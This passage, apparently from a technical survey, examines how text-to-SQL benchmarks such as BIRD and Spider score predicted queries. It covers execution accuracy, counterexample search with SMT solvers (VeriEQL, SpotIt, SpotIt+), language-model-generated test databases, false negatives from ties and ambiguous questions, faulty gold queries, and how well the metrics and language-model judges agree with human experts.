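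BIRD has not adopted test suites. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025) lists BIRD's three metrics as execution accuracy, soft F1 and R-VES, and the procedure that Kakkar and colleagues followed in August 2026 still runs each pair of queries on one database. *CodeS* justifies relying on execution accuracy for BIRD on the grounds that its databases hold so many values that false positives should be rare.

BIRD's databases are far larger than Spider's, but they did not lower execution accuracy's false-positive rate. Ascoli and colleagues estimated that rate for five systems on BIRD at 11.1% to 17.9% of all questions. Four of the five had a higher rate there than on Spider, though some of the systems were slightly different versions from those run on Spider. The strict standard Ascoli and colleagues used does not explain this result, because they applied it to both benchmarks.

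Running the 2020 program on BIRD would not be enough to build test suites for it. A gold query that removes the currency sign from a salary stored as text and converts the rest to a number would not give a meaningful result on random text. The program would first have to identify the format of each column.

Spider 2.0 does not appear to have an official suite of this kind either. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) describes Spider 2.0's scoring as closer to measuring task completion. The benchmark's tasks can involve several rounds of running SQL, planning and debugging on commercial platforms such as BigQuery and Snowflake. A test suite would need many versions of each company database on the right platform, and a system that explores the data as it works might have to repeat the whole task on every version.

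## Searching for a database on which two queries differ

A test suite is built before the predicted queries are available. Its databases test the parts of the gold query, so they can miss a mistake that a system adds, such as the extra condition `name != 'Ben'`. An alternative is to search, once the predicted query is available, for a *counterexample database*, one on which it returns a different result from the gold query. Because the search uses both queries, it can add a row for Ben, which the extra condition would exclude.

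Klopfenstein and colleagues built their evaluation tool, SpotIt, around such a search. It uses a program, introduced in *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), that turns the search into a problem in logic.

### Turning two queries into a formula

VeriEQL starts with tables whose contents are unknown and asks which contents would make the two results differ.

1. It gives each table at most $K$ rows, where $K$ is a small number. Every cell is a variable, and every row has a marker for whether it exists, so the same variables also cover smaller tables.
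2. It writes the schema's rules as constraints. In People, for example, no two rows may have the same id.
3. It writes each query as constraints that connect the cells to the query's result. A WHERE clause removes a row from the result unless the condition is true for that row's variables.
4. It adds the requirement that the two results differ.

If $\Phi_C$ stands for the schema's rules, $\Phi_g$ and $\Phi_p$ for the gold and predicted queries, and $R_g$ and $R_p$ for their results, the whole formula is

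$$\Phi = \Phi_C \wedge \Phi_g \wedge \Phi_p \wedge (R_g \neq R_p)$$

VeriEQL passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If the solver finds such values, they form the rows of a counterexample database. If it proves that none exist, the queries return the same result on every database with at most $K$ rows per table.

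Take P2 with $K = 1$. People then has a single row, with an unknown name and an unknown age $a$. The gold query returns that person if $a \geq 34$, and P2 does so if $a > 34$. Anyone who meets P2's condition also meets the gold query's, so the results can differ only if

$$a \geq 34 \;\wedge\; \neg(a > 34)$$

The only solution is $a = 34$, so the solver returns a table with one person aged 34. SpotIt then runs both queries on this table in SQLite to confirm the difference. The gold query returns the person and P2 returns nothing, so P2 fails.

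The same search gives these verdicts on the five predictions, using BIRD's rule that duplicate rows don't matter.

| | Smallest counterexample database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P1: `NOT age < 34` | none exists | accepts |
| P2: `age > 34` | one person aged 34 | rejects |
| P3: `age >= 30` | one person aged 30 to 33 | rejects |
| P4: adds the age column | one person aged 34 or over | rejects |
| P5: adds DISTINCT | none under set comparison | accepts |

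In practice, SpotIt never searches for a counterexample to P4, because it examines only predictions whose results match the gold query's on the benchmark's own database. P5 would fail too under bag comparison, but only if $K$ is at least 2, because the counterexample needs two people with the same name.

Small tables can also expose mistakes in longer queries. He and colleagues discuss an exercise from the programming site LeetCode, which asks for pages that a user's friends like and the user does not. One query uses an ordinary join, and the other uses LEFT JOIN, which keeps rows that have no match and fills the missing columns with NULL. Using at most two rows per table, the solver finds a case where the user has no friends. The first query correctly returns nothing, while the second returns rows of NULL.

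He et al. tried VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries, most of them from LeetCode. It either found a counterexample or proved equivalence up to the bound for 77% of them. The best earlier program of this kind did so for less than 2%, mainly because real queries use features that it did not support.

### What the search can miss

The guarantee covers only tables with up to $K$ rows. Suppose a question asks for the ten oldest people and the prediction has `LIMIT 6` instead of `LIMIT 10`. The two queries agree on every People table with six rows or fewer, so a search with $K = 5$ finds no difference. Running them on BIRD's large databases would usually reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to keep the original test alongside the search.

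Most of the differences that SpotIt finds need very few rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the row limit $K$ from 1 to 7 for one system and found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three. They settled on $K = 5$. Because the search stopped at seven rows, we can't tell from this experiment how many differences would need 50.

SpotIt also counts a pair of queries as a pass if its search does not finish within 600 seconds of computing time, or if SpotIt cannot translate a query into constraints, such as one that ranks rows with the function `RANK`. The score after SpotIt is therefore an upper limit on the share of predictions that agree with the gold query on all small databases.

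SpotIt runs the queries in SQLite as a final step because VeriEQL can report a difference that SQLite does not produce. VeriEQL's model of sorting is imprecise, and it may order tied rows differently from SQLite. Between 4% and 7% of the counterexamples failed this check, so SpotIt did not count them.

Some programs can prove that two queries are equivalent on tables of any size. *QED* (Wang, Pan and Cheung, 2024) reports proofs for 299 of 444 query pairs from Calcite, a toolkit for building database software, and for 979 of 1,287 pairs from the database CockroachDB. When such a program fails to find a proof, it does not supply a counterexample, so the result does not show whether a benchmark should mark the prediction right or wrong.

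### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues extended VeriEQL to handle BIRD, whose queries often manipulate text and dates. VeriEQL represented a date as a single whole number, which is enough for comparing two dates but not for extracting the year. SpotIt uses separate variables for year, month and day, with constraints for the length of each month and for leap years. Changes like this raised the share of query pairs that the solver could handle from 84–87% to 94–97%, depending on the text-to-SQL system. When SpotIt found a counterexample, it took less than 4 seconds on average for every system.

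SpotIt can also reuse its counterexamples. When it finds a database on which one system's query and the reference query return different results, it runs every other system's query for that question on the same database. This cross-checking lowers scores by another 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. It can also detect differences in queries that the solver doesn't support, because SpotIt only has to run them. However, a system's score then depends slightly on which other systems are in the comparison.

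The table shows the six systems with the highest execution accuracy on BIRD's development set, scored in per cent before and after SpotIt with cross-checking.

| System | Execution accuracy | Rank | After SpotIt | Rank | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32 | 1 | 57.82 | 4 | 13.5 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53 | 2 | 59.13 | 1 | 11.4 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36 | 3 | 55.02 | 6 | 14.3 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23 | 4 | 59.00 | 2 | 10.2 |
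| CSC-7B | 69.17 | 5 | 57.95 | 3 | 11.2 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67 | 6 | 55.80 | 5 | 11.9 |

The other four systems keep their places. Across all ten, the drop ranges from 10.2 to 14.3 points with cross-checking and from 9.8 to 13.5 without it. (The paper's introduction gives 11.3 to 14.2, which doesn't match its own table of scores.)

Six of the 45 pairs of systems change order, giving a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.73. Zhong and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.98 when they compared execution accuracy with test-suite accuracy in 2020. The top five systems on BIRD start within about two points of one another, so small differences in how far their scores drop are enough to reorder them.

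### Are the lost points hidden errors?

The leader's drop of 13.5 points comes from 207 queries that pass on BIRD's database but return a different result from the gold query on some other database. Strictly, all of them are hidden errors, but a counterexample shows only that two queries disagree, and the gold query may be the wrong one.

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected the counterexamples for 50 of the leader's queries, chosen at random. The prediction was wrong in only 26% of the cases. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the gold query was faulty in most of the rest.

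If the sample is representative, about 3.5 of the 13.5 points come from predictions that are wrong in the broad sense. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 5 points. The overestimate of the leader's accuracy is still noticeable, but much smaller than the raw drop.

One of the faulty gold queries makes a mistake like P2's. The question asks for transactions after 1 January 2012, but the gold query uses `>=`, which includes that day. SpotIt finds a database with a transaction on that date, just as it finds one with a person aged 34 for P2. Each database shows only that the two queries disagree, so someone has to read the question to tell that the mistake is in the gold query here and was in the prediction for P2.

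When ten systems all disagree with the same gold query, that is a strong sign that the gold query is wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test but failed SpotIt's. Klopfenstein and colleagues judged 31 of those gold queries to be faulty and three of the questions to be ambiguous, leaving two questions that the systems got wrong. Failing these 36 questions lowers every system's score by 2.3 points and doesn't affect the ranking.

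Other faulty gold queries do affect the ranking, because a system can lose the point by interpreting the question correctly and keep it by repeating the annotator's mistake. The leader's fall from first to fourth is therefore weak evidence that it makes more mistakes than the systems that overtook it.

Part of the drop may also come from the rule for comparing results. One published counterexample separates two queries that differ only in DISTINCT, like P5 and the gold query about People. Set comparison cannot distinguish such a pair on any database, so SpotIt seems to have used a stricter rule than BIRD's in at least some cases.

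### Databases written by a language model

Habibollah and Rafiei's system, SynSQL, builds each database from the question and the schema, without using either query. It therefore makes one new database for each question, whereas SpotIt makes one for each pair of queries it can distinguish.

A language model first selects the tables and columns that the question might need. It does this three times with different amounts of randomness, keeps everything it selected at least once and then adds related columns. Next it fills the tables with rows. In a step called the critic, a language model scores the data from 1 to 10 on criteria such as valid keys, variety and relevance to the question. If the average is below 8, the model tries again using the critic's suggestions, for up to three rounds.

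For a question about which country the oldest racing driver comes from, one of the critic's suggestions was to include several drivers born on the same day. Such a tie would expose a query that handles ties differently from the gold query.

The gold query does not affect the data, but it still determines the score, since a prediction must match the gold query's result on both the original and the new database. These are the scores in per cent, with GPT-4.1-mini generating the data for BIRD and Spider and Gemini 3 Flash for Spider 2.0.

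| Benchmark | System | Original database | Both databases | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Gemini-SQL | 72.10 | 65.76 | 6.3 |
| BIRD | CSC-SQL | 71.06 | 61.99 | 9.1 |
| BIRD | Alpha-SQL | 69.23 | 60.43 | 8.8 |
| BIRD | RSL-SQL | 67.47 | 60.04 | 7.4 |
| BIRD | OmniSQL | 66.75 | 58.54 | 8.2 |
| Spider | DAIL-SQL | 80.66 | 77.56 | 3.1 |
| Spider | DIN-SQL | 80.46 | 76.31 | 4.2 |
| Spider | C3 | 77.76 | 72.05 | 5.7 |
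| Spider | Graphix | 77.51 | 74.37 | 3.1 |
| Spider 2.0 (SQLite) | GPT-5.4 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 14.1 |
| Spider 2.0 (SQLite) | OmniSQL | 12.59 | 7.41 | 5.2 |

The order of the systems changes only on Spider, where Graphix overtakes C3. On BIRD, Gemini-SQL's lead over CSC-SQL grows from 1.0 to 3.8 points. The Spider 2.0 figures are rough because that part of the benchmark has only 135 questions, so GPT-5.4's drop of 14.1 points represents 19 questions.

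The size of the drops depends heavily on how the model writes the data. When GPT-4.1-mini filled the full schema in one pass, with no column selection and no critic, the drops on BIRD were only 2.6 to 3.9 points. With the full procedure they were more than twice as large.

SynSQL can test any query that the database can run, including those that SpotIt's solver doesn't support, but it isn't guaranteed to find a database on which two queries differ. For a question about people aged 34 or over, the language model might well include a person aged 34 in the database, but there is no guarantee that it will.

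A more common problem is that the gold query returns no rows on the new database. This happened for about 18% of questions in BIRD, 7% in Spider and 20% in Spider 2.0. On those questions, a wrong prediction passes the second test if it also returns no rows.

Habibollah and Rafiei examined 84 such failures from a random sample of 500 BIRD questions. In 40 cases the model had left out a table or column that the gold query uses. In the other 44 the values didn't fit, for example "Prague 1" where the gold query has "Prague". They attribute 17 of these 44 to missing or inconsistent information in BIRD.

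An empty gold result can also make a good prediction fail. One question asks for the ID of the superpower "cryokinesis", and the gold query searches for "Cryokinesis" with a capital C. SynSQL's data follow the question's spelling, so the gold query returns nothing there. A prediction with `LIKE 'cryokinesis'`, which ignores case in SQLite, would find the power in both databases, so it would pass on the original and fail on SynSQL's.

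### Conflicting scores on Spider 2.0

Klopfenstein and colleagues also ran SpotIt on the 135 SQLite questions of Spider 2.0, where it was less effective than on BIRD. The solver could handle only 61% of the OmniSQL queries that had passed the original test and 51% of GPT-5's. More than half of the unsupported queries use window functions, such as `RANK`. SpotIt still found counterexamples for 16 of OmniSQL's queries and 8 of GPT-5's, which lowered OmniSQL's score from 34.1% to 22.2% and GPT-5's from 42.2% to 36.3%.

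OmniSQL's starting score of 34.1% is hard to reconcile with the 12.59% that Habibollah and Rafiei report for the same number of SQLite questions. The lower figure is close to the results in *OmniSQL* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, which reports 11.9% for a single answer and 13.3% for a majority vote among eight.

A more lenient comparison rule probably doesn't explain the gap. It should have raised other systems' scores too, but GPT-5 scored 42.2% in one study and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% in the other. It seems more likely that the studies ran OmniSQL differently, but the cause is unclear. The 34.1% is therefore an unreliable baseline for measuring OmniSQL's drop.

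### Counterexamples that could never occur

SpotIt's solver can generate any rows that the schema allows, including some that would never exist in practice. One BIRD question asks for the average "build up play speed" of the football team Heart of Midlothian. The prediction uses `AVG`, which skips missing values. The gold query divides the sum by the number of rows, including those with no recorded speed. The two results differ only if a speed is missing, and none are missing in BIRD's data. Someone who uses this database could reasonably object to marking the prediction wrong.

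*SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this objection with a new version of SpotIt, from the same team, that infers extra rules from the benchmark's own data and adds them to the solver's constraints. (The team's 2025 paper uses the same name for SpotIt with cross-checking.) It looks for five kinds of rule. From the three-row People table, it would infer the following.

| Kind of rule | Inferred from People |
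|---|---|
| A number stays within a range | ages lie between 20 and 51 |
| A column has a fixed list of values | the only ages are 20, 40 and 51 |
| A column has no missing values | everyone has a name and an age |
| One column determines another | people with the same name have the same age |
| One number never exceeds another | nothing, since age is the only number besides the key |

Some of these rules hold only because the example table is small. The fixed list of ages rules out everyone aged 30 to 34, so it would let P2 and P3 pass again. SpotIt+ therefore uses a language model, GPT-5.1, to judge whether each rule is likely to hold beyond the example data. The model can reject a rule or widen a range. If the patients in a database are aged 30 to 60, for instance, it may change the limits to 0 and 120.

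This check matters for a BIRD question about bank accounts in districts where the average income exceeds 8,000 but is no more than 9,000. The prediction uses `> 8000`, while the gold query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which includes 8,000. Incomes in the data start at 8,110, so a range taken directly from the data would exclude 8,000, the only value on which the queries differ. After the language model relaxes the range, the solver finds a district in Prague with an average income of exactly 8,000. This counterexample is realistic, but it counts against the prediction even though the error is in the gold query, which should exclude 8,000.

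The extra rules reduced the drop by between a quarter and a third. In this study, the ten systems lost 8.7 to 12.5 points without the rules, slightly less than in the 2025 paper, and 6.1 to 8.8 points with them. The rules also brought the ranking closer to the official one. CSC-32B, which had fallen from first to fourth in 2025, came second, 0.13 points behind GenaSQL-2. Its larger fall in the earlier study therefore depended partly on data that BIRD's users are unlikely to encounter.

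SynSQL gives similar figures on BIRD with a very different method. These are the drops, in points, for the three systems that appear under the same names in both studies.

| System | SpotIt with cross-checking (2025) | SpotIt+ (2026) | SynSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-SQL | 14.3 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| RSL-SQL | 11.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| OmniSQL | 12.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

The two methods may be rejecting different queries, so their agreement could be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that roughly 7 to 9 points is a better estimate of how often these systems differ from the gold query on plausible data. The estimate is of little use for judging how often the systems are wrong, because both methods count every disagreement as an error in the prediction.

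Which databases count as plausible remains a matter of judgement. One BIRD question asks for the most common chemical bond type, and another asks for the most common nationality among racing drivers. For both, the prediction and the gold query differ only if a value is missing, and neither column has missing values in the data. The language model kept the rule against missing values for bonds but not for nationalities. SpotIt+ therefore accepts the prediction about bonds and rejects the one about drivers, although both predictions handle missing values the same way.

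The five kinds of rule also cannot express many facts about the world, such as that the basketball team with the higher score wins, and none of them connects columns in different tables. Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of rules to the people who use the database.

### What a pass proves

The table assumes that each query has one fixed result on each database and that the programs work as intended.

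| Method | What a pass proves | Where the queries may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | the clauses match after the script's simplifications | in anything the script ignores, such as constants or join conditions |
| Execution accuracy | same result on the benchmark's database | on any other database |
| Test-suite accuracy | same result on every database in the suite | on data that the suite lacks |
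| SpotIt, completed search | same result on the benchmark's database and on every database with at most $K$ rows per table | on larger databases |
| SpotIt, time-out or unsupported query | same result on the benchmark's database and on any databases used for cross-checking | on any other database, apart from sizes the search had already ruled out |
| SpotIt+, completed search | same result on the benchmark's database and on every database with at most $K$ rows per table that obeys the inferred rules | on larger databases or data that break those rules |
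| SynSQL | same result on the benchmark's database and on one generated database | on any other database |
| QED, proof found | same result on every database that the schema allows | nowhere |

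## False negatives: how a correct query is rejected

Comparing results should never reject a query that is equivalent to the gold query. As Zhong and colleagues point out, test-suite accuracy therefore has no false negatives in the strict sense. The few exceptions come from time-outs, ties that the query does not break, and evaluation scripts that require a row order SQL does not guarantee.

False negatives in the broad sense are common, because comparing rows does not show whether the person who asked the question would mind a difference such as P4's extra column.

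### The right answer in another form

Suppose the question is "What are the names and ages of the people aged 34 or over?" and the gold query is `SELECT name, age FROM People WHERE age >= 34`. The table again contains a second Ana, also aged 40. Many people would accept any of the following predictions, which keep the gold query's condition.

| Change from the gold query | BIRD's rule | Spider's usual script |
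|---|---|---|
| `SELECT age, name` | rejects | accepts |
| `SELECT id, name, age` | rejects | rejects |
| `SELECT name, CAST(age AS TEXT)`, which returns the age as text | rejects | rejects |
| adds `GROUP BY name, age`, which lists Ana once | accepts | rejects |

A system can lose a point on BIRD for column order alone. One question asks for the highest bilirubin level on record and for the patient's ID, sex and birthday. The gold query returns the level first. The system presented in *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns the same four columns with the level last, so its query is marked wrong.

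Extra columns are harder to judge, because they sometimes make an answer more useful. For "Who is the oldest person?", Zhong and colleagues accept that a list of names and ages, sorted from oldest to youngest, also makes sense. A missing column is usually a real mistake, but not if the question does not specify which column to return. A BIRD question asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The gold query returns the driver's ID number, so a query that returns the driver's name fails. Even a rule that allows extra columns would reject it, since the ID is missing.

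Numbers and dates can also have several acceptable forms. *BADGER* (2026), which concerns company data, gives the example of $1,234,568 in place of $1,234,567.89. Most managers would treat these as the same figure, but the two don't match under BIRD's rule or Spider's. Similarly, "5 January 2012" does not match "2012-01-05". *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found that a system passes seven questions in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake platform, only if it removes quotation marks from its output, which the questions never mention.

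*BADGER* also lists differing column names, such as "revenue" for "total_revenue", as a cause of false negatives. This affects scripts that compare column headings as well as rows. BIRD's script compares only the rows, although *BADGER* suggests otherwise.

### Ties and other undefined results

Ties can also cause a correct query to be rejected. Suppose Di is added to the People table and ties with Ben as the oldest person, at 51. If the gold query uses `LIMIT 1` and happens to return Ben, a prediction that returns Di fails, and so does one that returns both.

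In an early audit of the benchmarks, Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, counted the gold queries whose results could depend on ties. They found 234 in Spider's development set (23%) and 321 in BIRD's (21%). Most of these use `LIMIT 1`, but some have a less obvious problem with grouping:

```sql
SELECT name, id FROM People GROUP BY name
```

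If two women are named Ana, this query returns one row for both, and SQLite may give either woman's id. Stricter database systems, such as PostgreSQL, return an error instead. Pourreza and Rafiei found 51 gold queries of this kind in Spider's development set and 20 in BIRD's.

To measure the effect on scores, Pourreza and Rafiei rewrote the `LIMIT 1` queries to return all tied rows, repaired the grouping, and scored the new queries as if a system had written them. The rewritten set scored 92.3% on Spider and 96.9% on BIRD, so about 80 of the 206 rewritten Spider queries failed, and about 48 of the 252 on BIRD. A system that answered every question correctly but always returned all ties would lose those points. The loss may be larger on Spider because they used test-suite accuracy there, and generated databases can contain ties that the original data lack, and partly because Spider needed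 more grouping repairs.

Ties cause more trouble when the two queries run on different database systems. Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, copied BIRD's databases into PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse and automatically translated the gold queries for each system. Under a comparison rule that allows for ties, 95–97% of the translations returned an equivalent result. Under BIRD's own rule, the share was 14 to 16 percentage points lower, which Royer and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in row order and tie-breaking.

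### Questions with two fair readings

One Spider question asks for the id and name of car makers with more than three models. The database has both a short name, "Ford", and a full name, "Ford Motor Company". The gold query returns the short name, so a query that returns the full name fails. Similarly, a question in BIRD about a doctor's diagnosis could refer to a column in either the patients table or the examinations table.

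Jin and Zhu found that 78 of 498 questions in BIRD's Mini-Dev set, about 16%, had more than one reasonable reading or left the required output unclear. The share was similar in Spider 2.0-Snow, at 18 of 121. Even experts cannot settle some cases. Pourreza and Rafiei judged a sample of Spider queries and still disagreed about four questions after reading each other's reasons.

### Wrong gold queries

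To measure how much wrong gold queries and other annotation errors affect rankings, Jin and Zhu checked 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which took it from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rankings before and after the corrections had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each question counts for one percentage point, so chance probably explains some of the changes between closely matched systems. But the ranking on the uncorrected 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample is unlikely to be the main cause of the reordering.

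### Fitting the system to the benchmark

Developers can avoid some false negatives by making their systems answer as the annotators would. Wang and colleagues' system has a final step that adds, deletes or reorders output columns, guided by nine worked examples. This step raised its score on BIRD's development set from 73.20% to 73.92%. Another of the system's rules makes some answers worse. Like BIRD's own hints, it calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, so someone born in December 2000 is counted as 26 in January 2026 instead of 25. Jin and Zhu count this formula as an annotation error, but a query that calculates age correctly may fail on the original benchmark.

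The incentive to copy such habits grows as scores rise. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 294 BIRD questions on which the leading system and at least eight of the nine others failed the ordinary execution test. If faulty gold queries cause most of these failures, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on the development set, but some of the questions may just be hard.

Wang and colleagues also corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. On those questions, their system's accuracy with a single query rose from 44.7% to 65.8%, while that of a competing model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, rose only from 42.0% to 43.9%. Arctic may have learned the annotators' habits in training. But Wang and colleagues chose the corrected answers, which may have favoured their own system.

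### Why more databases make it worse

Adding databases reduces false positives but gives an acceptable query more chances to fail. Suppose a query is not equivalent to the gold query but returns the same result on a share $s$ of generated databases. If the databases are independent, the query passes a suite of $k$ databases with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = s^k$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $k = 42$, the average $k$ for Spider, the query passes about 12% of the time. The formula is the same whether the difference is a serious mistake or one that no user would notice, so a suite thorough enough to catch rare mistakes will also reject queries for harmless differences.

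On BIRD's question about Behcet disease, a query that counts patients instead of examinations passes on the original data and fails only on SpotIt's counterexample.

The effect is strongest when the generated data break a rule that everyone takes for granted. In Zhong and colleagues' basketball example, the queries might look like this:

```sql
SELECT game_id FROM games WHERE A_wins = 1        -- gold query

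SELECT game_id FROM games WHERE scoreA > scoreB   -- predicted query
```

The two queries agree on every real game. If a generator fills the three columns independently, with A_wins equally likely to be 0 or 1, their conditions disagree on about half the rows. The queries would then return the same list from a table of ten games only about once in a thousand tries, so a correct query would almost always fail.

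Newer generators can still have this problem. *SQLoom* (2026) creates counterexample databases by changing existing data, for example by copying rows under new keys or altering values close to a constant in the query. It checks that the new database has valid keys and column types and no missing values where the schema forbids them. Changing A_wins from 1 to 0 without changing the scores would pass these checks. So would copying Ana's row under a new id, and P5 would then fail under bag comparison.

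Some harmless differences are easy to exclude. Klopfenstein and colleagues set their solver to ignore counterexamples in which one query returns nothing and the other returns NULL. Without that exception, a query that finds the latest date with `MAX` could be rejected because it returns NULL on an empty table.

### What the remedies let in

Most remedies for false negatives relax the comparison, which also lets some wrong queries pass.

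| Remedy | Acceptable answer it allows | Wrong answer it may also allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore column order | age and name instead of name and age | managers listed as employees and employees as managers |
| Allow extra columns | P4 | every column in the table, when the user wanted only names |
| Ignore duplicates | P5 | one Ana instead of two, when the list is for planning dinner seats |
| Allow numbers to differ by 0.01 | 33.33 instead of 33.3333 | an interest rate of 0.035 instead of 0.031 |
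| Accept any tied row | Di instead of Ben | depends on how the rule treats additional rows |
| Accept several gold queries | a count of patients or of examinations | a wrong query that happens to match any one of them |

Recent papers combine these remedies in different ways. *EvoSQL* (2026) ignores column order but requires the same row order, because the order of rows can be part of the answer. *ABISS* (2026) ignores both and also allows extra columns if they do not change the answer to the question, but the results must still agree on whether missing values are included. *Query Carefully* (2025) has a narrower "soft correct" level that allows only differences in identifiers, such as id. It would accept an added id but still reject P4, since age is not an identifier.

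*UniQL* (2026) takes the opposite approach, counting duplicates and enforcing row order when a query asks for sorting. The paper acknowledges that these rules reject some reasonable queries when the benchmark's builders translate gold queries for other database systems, so people review the uncertain cases. Human review works while building a benchmark, but not for scoring thousands of predictions automatically.

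Royer and colleagues instead adjust the rule to each question. In their method, DF-Match, a language model determines whether the question asks for a ranking and whether it fixes the number of rows. For ranked questions, a program derives two more queries from the gold query. One returns the values used for sorting, which reveals ties. The other returns every row that could have filled the last place allowed by the `LIMIT`. For a question asking for the oldest person, this query would return both Ben and Di, so either name would pass.

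A single human annotator judged 103 cases where DF-Match and BIRD's rule disagreed, and agreed with DF-Match in 96.1% of them. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it does not include any mistakes that the two rules share.

Royer and colleagues argue that DF-Match never accepts a wrong answer if the language model classifies the question correctly. This can be true only of the comparison of results, because P2 and P3 still return the right names on the original People table. For ranked questions where the number of rows is not fixed, the row check requires only the beginning of the predicted result to match, so a query that lists everyone from oldest to youngest could pass that check for "Who is the oldest person?"

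Ambiguous questions need a different remedy, because adjusting the comparison cannot make a count of patients match a count of examinations. Zhong and colleagues, and later Pourreza and Rafiei, suggest giving such questions several gold queries, as machine translation tests do with reference translations. However, annotators would have to think of every reasonable reading, and each added query increases the chance that a wrong prediction matches a gold result by coincidence.

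An organisation can also define its terms before anyone asks a question. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) compares queries with approved, executable definitions of business measures. One definition can serve many questions, so nobody has to write a separate gold query for each. The method depends on someone having defined the measure, which is more realistic for monthly revenue than for an unusual question.

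The last option is to state the required output in the question. Jin and Zhu rewrote the French Grand Prix question to specify that it covers every year of the race and asks for the driver's id. This makes the comparison fairer without accepting more wrong queries. However, the new question is twice as long, and few users would write it that way. A benchmark of such questions no longer tests whether a system can interpret an ordinary, vague question.

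Correcting the gold queries but not the questions is not enough. When Jin and Zhu did this, the ranking of the 16 systems had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after all corrections.

### Queries that call a language model

Some database systems now let a query call a language model while it runs. In Google's BigQuery, for example, a query can use a model to select the positive film reviews. Two sensible prompts may give different results for borderline reviews, so a correct query may not reproduce the gold result.

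*The Stochastic Shift* gives the example of counting the positive reviews of one film. The gold query prompts the model to determine whether each review is positive, and the predicted query uses the prompt "Is this review positive?" The gold query counts 9 reviews and the prediction counts 11, including all 9. Execution accuracy marks the prediction wrong because the counts differ. Ignoring column order or allowing for ties would not help, and a numerical tolerance wide enough to accept 11 would also accept many real counting errors.

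The paper tested execution accuracy on queries that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for BigQuery and for ThalamusDB, a research system. The queries were first checked by hand for validity. Execution accuracy accepted only 36% of the valid queries on BigQuery and 25% on ThalamusDB. The samples were small. These rates correspond to 9 of 25 valid queries on BigQuery and 3 of 12 on ThalamusDB.

An alternative is to split each query into two parts. The first contains the ordinary SQL, with the call to the language model replaced by a condition that is always true, and the second contains the call itself. A program runs the full queries and both parts, then gives the results to a language model, which rates the similarity of the predicted and gold queries from 1 to 5. A score above 3 counts as correct.

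This method accepted all 25 valid queries on BigQuery and 11 of the 12 on ThalamusDB, but it also accepted one of the 14 flawed queries. Its verdicts depend on whether the judge correctly identifies when differently worded requests mean the same thing, which comparing rows cannot establish.

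## How far the metrics agree with human judges

Two studies compared the metrics with experts' judgments of whether predicted queries answered the question. Cohen's kappa between execution accuracy and the experts was 0.62 in one study and 0.26 in the other. Each study also tested a language model as a judge, and in both the model agreed with the experts more closely than execution accuracy did.

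### Three experts and 200 predictions

Kim and colleagues took 200 predictions for BIRD from two systems, TA-ACL and SuperSQL. Half of them returned the gold result. Three experts judged every prediction separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges.

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
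|---|---|---|---|
| Same result as the gold query | 79 | 21 | 100 |
| Different result | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the 21 and the 17, but its table of accuracies fits only this arrangement.)

Execution accuracy agrees with the experts on 79 + 83 = 162 predictions, or 81%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Execution accuracy accepts 50% of the predictions and the experts accept 48%, so two unrelated judges with these habits would both accept 24% and both reject 26%. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

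$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.81 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.62$$

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the total. Execution accuracy accepts 100 predictions and the experts accept 96, but they disagree about 38 predictions. In one disagreement, the experts accepted a prediction that returns the total number of test takers at schools in Fresno, 6,070, while the gold query lists a number for each school.

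### Asking a language model

*The Stochastic Shift* describes the two prompts used by LLM-SQL-Solver, an early model judge from Zhao and colleagues. With "Miniature & Mull", the model invents a small database, works out what each query would return on it and looks for a difference. This is an informal version of SpotIt's search, but the model may get the results wrong. With "Explain & Compare", the model describes the logic of each query and decides whether the two have the same purpose.

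LLM-SQL-Solver is given the schema and the two queries, but not the question or the results of running the queries. When Kim and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on their 200 predictions, its kappa with the human judges was 0.52, lower than execution accuracy's.

Their own judge, FLEX, runs both queries first and then chooses between two prompts.

- **If the results match**, the model looks for a hidden error. It checks for wrong tables or columns, wrong conditions, mishandled missing values, mishandled ties or repeated rows, and unnecessary clauses. The prompt leaves out the results, because seeing that they match makes the model more likely to accept a flawed query.
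- **If the results differ**, the model looks for an acceptable reason. The difference may lie only in the columns or the format of the values, the question may have several answers, or the gold query may be wrong. This prompt includes both results.

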